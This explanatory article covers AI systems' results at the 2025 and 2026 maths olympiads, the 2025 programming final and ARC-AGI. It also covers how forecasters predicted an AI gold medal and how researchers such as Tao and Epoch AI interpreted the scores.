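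Epoch noticed that the released model and the gold model both approach geometry differently from most models. Most models convert geometry problems to coordinates and work through the algebra, as OpenAI's model did on the geometry problem at IMO 2025. The gold model mostly used properties of circles and angles, which is closer to what a student would write. Epoch suggests that Google may have trained it on data from AlphaGeometry, which reasons in similar terms. A Google representative has said that the company used data from AlphaProof, a formal system from 2024, to train Deep Think, which writes its proofs in prose.

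### The programming final

On 4 September 2025, another advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely in the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku, Azerbaijan. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) distinguish this version from the "lightweight version" in the Gemini app, but do not say how it differed from the IMO gold model.

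University teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. Judges run each submitted program on hidden test data, and a program that fails a single test earns nothing. The team that solves the most problems wins, and total time breaks ties. A team's total time is the sum of the minutes from the start of the contest to each correct solution, plus 20 minutes for every rejected submission on a problem the team eventually solves.

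Gemini started ten minutes after the students and solved ten problems with a total time of 677 minutes. It solved eight of them within 45 minutes and the other two within three hours. This would have placed it second among the 139 teams, of which the top four won gold medals. The ICPC confirmed that the solutions were complete and accepted but, like the IMO, did not validate the system that produced them. The marking was much less open to dispute than at the IMO, because a program either passes the tests or fails.

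The time is harder to interpret because an ICPC team consists of three students sharing one computer, whereas Google used several Gemini agents (copies of the model that can take actions) and has not said how many. Each agent proposed a solution and used a terminal to run code and tests. The agents then revised their solutions based on all the attempts so far. Running code gave them a check that the gold model had lacked, since a wrong output shows that a program is wrong even if it seems convincing. However, a program could pass the agents' own tests and still fail the judges' hidden ones.

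#### Problem C

Within the first half hour, Gemini solved Problem C, which no university team solved. The task is to set a network of ducts so that liquid flowing through it fills all of the connected reservoirs as quickly as possible. Ducts can be partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings.

Lin and Cheng write that Gemini solved the problem by giving each reservoir a priority value, finding the best duct setting for those priorities, and then searching for the right priorities.

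An invented example shows why this works. A pump supplies 12 litres a minute. Duct 1 sends three quarters of its liquid to reservoir A and one quarter to reservoir B, while duct 2 sends everything to B. The reservoirs are the same size, so the aim is to maximise the flow into whichever reservoir receives less.

If A has a priority of w and B has a priority of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, then a litre sent through duct 1 is worth 0.25 + 0.5w, and a litre sent through duct 2 is worth 1 − w. Once w is fixed, the best plan is to send all the liquid through the more valuable duct. In a large network, a program can use dynamic programming to make this choice at each junction, working backwards from the reservoirs and reusing the values it has already found.

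The best plan's value per minute is 12 times the larger of those two numbers. No setting can give both reservoirs more than this, because a weighted average of two flows is never less than the smaller one. Each choice of w gives an upper limit on the answer: 9.6 litres a minute when w is 0.2, 6 when it is 0.5, and 7.8 when it is 0.8. The minimax theorem guarantees that some setting achieves the lowest of these limits, which is 6 here. Sending two thirds of the liquid through duct 1 gives each reservoir 6 litres a minute.

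The last step is to find the best w. Plotted against w, the limit forms a bowl-shaped curve with only one low point, so a ternary search will find it. The search compares two points that divide the range into thirds, discards the outer third next to the higher point, and repeats. More reservoirs mean more priorities to set, so Gemini nested the searches, running a complete search over the second priority for each trial value of the first.

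#### OpenAI's perfect score

OpenAI's system did better, solving all twelve problems, while the best university team solved eleven. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that the system solved eleven problems on the first submission and the hardest one on the ninth. The eight rejected submissions would have added 160 minutes to its total time, but it would still have ranked first because it solved more problems than any team.

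GPT-5, a model already on sale, solved eleven problems. An experimental reasoning model solved the remaining one and chose which solutions to submit. Rohaninejad said that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. Google did train Gemini on very hard programming problems, but Lin and Cheng do not say whether it did so specifically for this contest.

Both companies' systems could run code, which neither had been able to do at the IMO. OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky said his company's system had no internet access.

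### ARC-AGI-2

The high ARC-AGI-2 scores associated with the Deep Think name belong to models released after the two contests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the benchmark's 2025 competition scored 24%.

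Google gave no ARC-AGI-2 score for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in its release post or model card. The first notable result came from a later model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45.1% with code execution, according to Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025). Ultra subscribers got access to that model on 4 December 2025. The February 2026 upgrade scored 84.6%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified that score on its semi-private set of puzzles.

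The extra computation was expensive. The February model reportedly cost $13.62 per task, about 14 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a standard Gemini model that reportedly scored 77.1% at about $0.96 per task. Deep Think's score was 7.5 percentage points higher. These costs may be imprecise, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks some figures as provisional estimates based on the price of Gemini 3 Pro.

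Other systems have since overtaken Deep Think. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private set in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In the 2026 competition, which uses a separate private set, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) calls the benchmark "effectively saturated". Attention has moved to ARC-AGI-3, where an AI agent must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar interactive environment. On the standard setup, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, compared with 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

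## Forecasts of an AI gold medal and how the result was read

In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was unlikely, but shortly before the 2025 contest, betting odds were close to even. The best-known early odds came from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In November 2021 they were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance and looked for an event on which their predictions differed.

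### Odds from 2021 and 2022

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms the following February. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest, and working within its time limits, would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. He had started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and that he would need to think more before saying how much higher. He never revised the figure, so Christiano used 16%.

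Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He defined this as Problem 6, unless Problem 6 was geometry, or Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was Problem 3. Under the second exception, Problem 3 counted as the hardest in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which was algebra, but not Problem 3, which was combinatorics, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). In 2025 the hardest problem was Problem 6, and neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved it. Christiano lost on the gold medal but was right about the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky had given no odds.

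Other forecasters were at least as doubtful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters put the probability of an AI gold medal in 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%.

Shortly before the contest, the median forecast for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was 2026, with a quarter of the probability on 2025 or earlier. A post quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* lists older medians that seem to come from the same question: 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Most of the change came in the first year, long before any AI had reached silver.

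### Prices before and after the contest

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, a market based on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet stood at 45% before the contest. A separate market about 2025 alone, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 44% about two weeks before the contest, down from 69% at some point after early April. Traders there had been discussing the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025, on which leading language models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in April, scored about 25%.

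After OpenAI's announcement, the price on the older market jumped to 93%. It later resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

Mowshowitz wrote that prediction markets "thought gold this year was unlikely", which overstates it a little, since market prices implied a chance of about 45%. The bigger surprise was probably that a language model won gold. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result for it. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver.

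### Why some questions resolved yes and others no

In a comment on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet. Formal and prose proofs both counted. The AI had to solve enough problems completely to reach the gold boundary without relying on partial credit, and it had 4.5 hours for each day's paper. It could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one itself. Its makers could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the best, or adjust the system after seeing the problems.

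He did not require official grading, because he expected companies to mark their own work and planned to accept their verdict if it looked defensible. The verdict of OpenAI's three medallists could therefore have been enough to settle the bet.

Other questions had stricter terms:

| Question | Condition that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at any IMO by the end of 2025 (Manifold) | System built before the contest; developers' own grading acceptable | Yes |
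| Gold by a publicly accessible AI at IMO 2025 (Manifold) | People outside the company must be able to run it | No |
| Gold by the end of 2025 (Polymarket) | Confirmation through the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize | Yes traded at 0.1 cents on the dollar |
| Date of the first open-source gold (Metaculus) | Open-source AI | Still open after the contest; estimate of 15 August 2026 |

Manifold's question *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no on 29 July. A yes required only that some people unconnected with the developer could run the model and produce the solutions, but neither the Gemini Deep Think model that won gold nor OpenAI's experimental model was available to the public when the problems came out.

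Polymarket, where people bet real money, tied its question to two outside competitions. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky had noticed this rule in 2021 and excluded it from his own forecast, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Someone who bet yes on Polymarket because they expected AI to become good enough could thus have been right about its ability and still lost the money. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows late trades that priced yes at almost nothing.

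### How far the result should move a reader

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%. By Bayes' rule, the gold doubles the odds that Yudkowsky was the better guide. A reader who had trusted them equally would now put 67% on Yudkowsky, and one who had put 80% on Christiano would lower that to 67%. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the first reader's confidence in him would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

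Christiano expressed the same calculation in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. The same calculation favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 3.7 to 1, or nearly two bits.

The result is limited evidence about the two men's wider views. Neither had studied the question for long, and Christiano thought it would be reasonable not to change one's views very much because of the outcome. He had expected any gold medal to come in a year with a low cutoff, probably from a traditional theorem prover. He thought AI had a better chance on Problems 1 and 4, geometry and functional equations than on hard combinatorics. His forecast of which problems AI could solve held up better than his forecast of the type of system. Four of the five problems solved in 2025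 arguably fit his list, but the winning systems were language models and the cutoff was 35.

He had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

### General methods and longer problems

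The people most impressed by the result stressed that the models had earned their scores by writing long proofs in ordinary language, with no program to check them. OpenAI said that its model used general techniques and had little training specific to the IMO. If so, similar methods might work wherever good answers are hard to check automatically.

Alexander Wei of OpenAI also pointed to how long the problems take to solve. He estimated that top human solvers need about 0.1 minutes for a problem from GSM8K (a test of school arithmetic), one minute for one from the MATH benchmark, ten for one from AIME (an American contest with short answers) and 100 for an IMO problem. In 2021 he had predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, which turned out to be too low. At the time, he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

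Sceptics doubted that the ability would carry over to other work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, noted that OpenAI's score was only slightly better than DeepMind's 2024 score, and that nobody outside OpenAI had seen direct evidence of greater generality. Kevin Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal and being unable to help the research mathematicians there. The mathematician Daniel Litt observed that contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, while good research takes months or years.

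OpenAI's perfect score at the programming final that September gave some support to the claim of generality, as did the report that Deep Think scored 35 without its IMO-specific material.

### Tao on test conditions

Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, warned against treating an AI's ability as a single quantity. He gave the example of a human team whose leader changes the conditions of the contest. The leader might give the students days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks, computer algebra and the internet. The leader might also let them work together, give them hints about promising approaches, submit only their best answers, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if no answer was good enough. The students would still have produced every solution, but their success rate could change enormously.

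Tao therefore declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the developers had not disclosed before the contest.

Official grading did not establish which of the conditions on Tao's list applied, because it covered only the finished proofs and companies could still choose not to disclose a poor score. Google said its gold-medal model worked on several solutions in parallel and received general hints, both advantages that Tao had described.

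Mowshowitz accepted most of this but thought it mattered mainly for comparing models. He argued that almost every high-school student would still score zero with nearly all of the advantages Tao described. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the gold was an illusion, but Tao's point is very strong for comparisons between models. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the 2025 problems in Huang and Yang's loop than when it picked the best of 32 attempts.

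### Epoch AI on the difficulty of the paper

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the 2025 problems were a poor test of AI capability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale called MOHS. An IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, Chen rated the first five problems at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 at 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had five problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems had reached 50.

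A system that could solve only problems rated 25 or lower would have scored 35 points, the same as one that could solve everything rated up to 45. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad by May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 exam had no problem rated 40, so it didn't show whether the gold-medal model could match AlphaProof's hardest solution.

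Problem 1, the easiest for humans, showed a weakness not reflected in the score. In the problem, n straight lines must cover a triangle of grid points with n points along each side. Contestants had to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The boundary contains 3n − 3 points. A line that does not run along a side meets the boundary in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n of them. This is too few when n is 4 or more, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem with one line fewer, and repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3.

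Chen's solution makes the final reduction in one sentence, while the solutions from both companies' models take paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that the models could not visually recognize that the remaining points form a smaller triangle.

Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because each could submit only one proof per problem and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

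Before the contest, Epoch AI had given only a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or produce a qualitatively creative solution. Two models then solved Problem 3. The contestants' results support the defence that this Problem 3 was unusually easy, since more than 15% of them solved it, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years. Epoch AI was right that the score was weak evidence about harder problems, but it had underestimated how soon language models would write five sound proofs in a row.

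The contest left unclear whether the gold model could solve more than the easier olympiad problems. Google's own tests on the new advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench showed that it could, though far from reliably.

### Perfect scores in Shanghai

Two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had earned full marks at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, names the systems as Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. The official graders also marked NVIDIA's entry. The report does not say who graded Huawei's solutions, so Huawei's score has weaker support.

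DeepMind planned to return in 2026 to try for a perfect score, according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, a July 2025 Ars Technica report. It is unclear whether it returned. Neither the Agence France-Presse report nor Chen's article in the South China Morning Post, both published in the days after the 2026 contest, mentions a Google entry.

The results from Shanghai show why Tao wanted a shared protocol. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), Xiaohongshu's 42 points came from a branch of its model inside a specially built system that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Google said that its 2025 model used no tools. Xiaohongshu's 42 and Google's 35 therefore came from different problems and conditions as well as different models.

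Unofficial tests suggest that the contest had become easy for the strongest systems. The investor Deedy Das said that four models he tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, all scored 42 on the 2026 problems. Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 in a run that cost 12 cents.

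### From contest problems to research

Google also used Deep Think beyond contests, as the basis for a research agent called Aletheia. Aletheia generates a candidate solution, checks it in ordinary language and revises it if the check finds a fault. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in February that Deep Think now scored up to 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench when given more computation, compared with 65.7% for the model that won gold. Aletheia reasoned better than Deep Think with less computation.

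Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems from the many that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. It also solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set drawn from mathematicians' own unpublished research. These results are more direct evidence of research ability than any olympiad score, because nobody had published a solution for the model to recall.

Much larger results followed that autumn from other companies' models. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In July 2025, Litt had asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", but a proof found with AI came sixteen months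 later.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean version, so its correctness did not depend on a panel of graders. Tao's question about selection still applies to claims about a model's capability. In October 2026, OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) puts the number attempted at about 4,000, a success rate of roughly 9%.

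Progress after the 2025 gold was rapid, as some had expected, but that does not make the 35-point score stronger evidence than it was at the time.

The forecasters' error in 2025 was typical of AI forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

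The Forecasting Research Institute found the same order in its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on the IMO and three AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But across all 38 resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and direct air capture of carbon dioxide.
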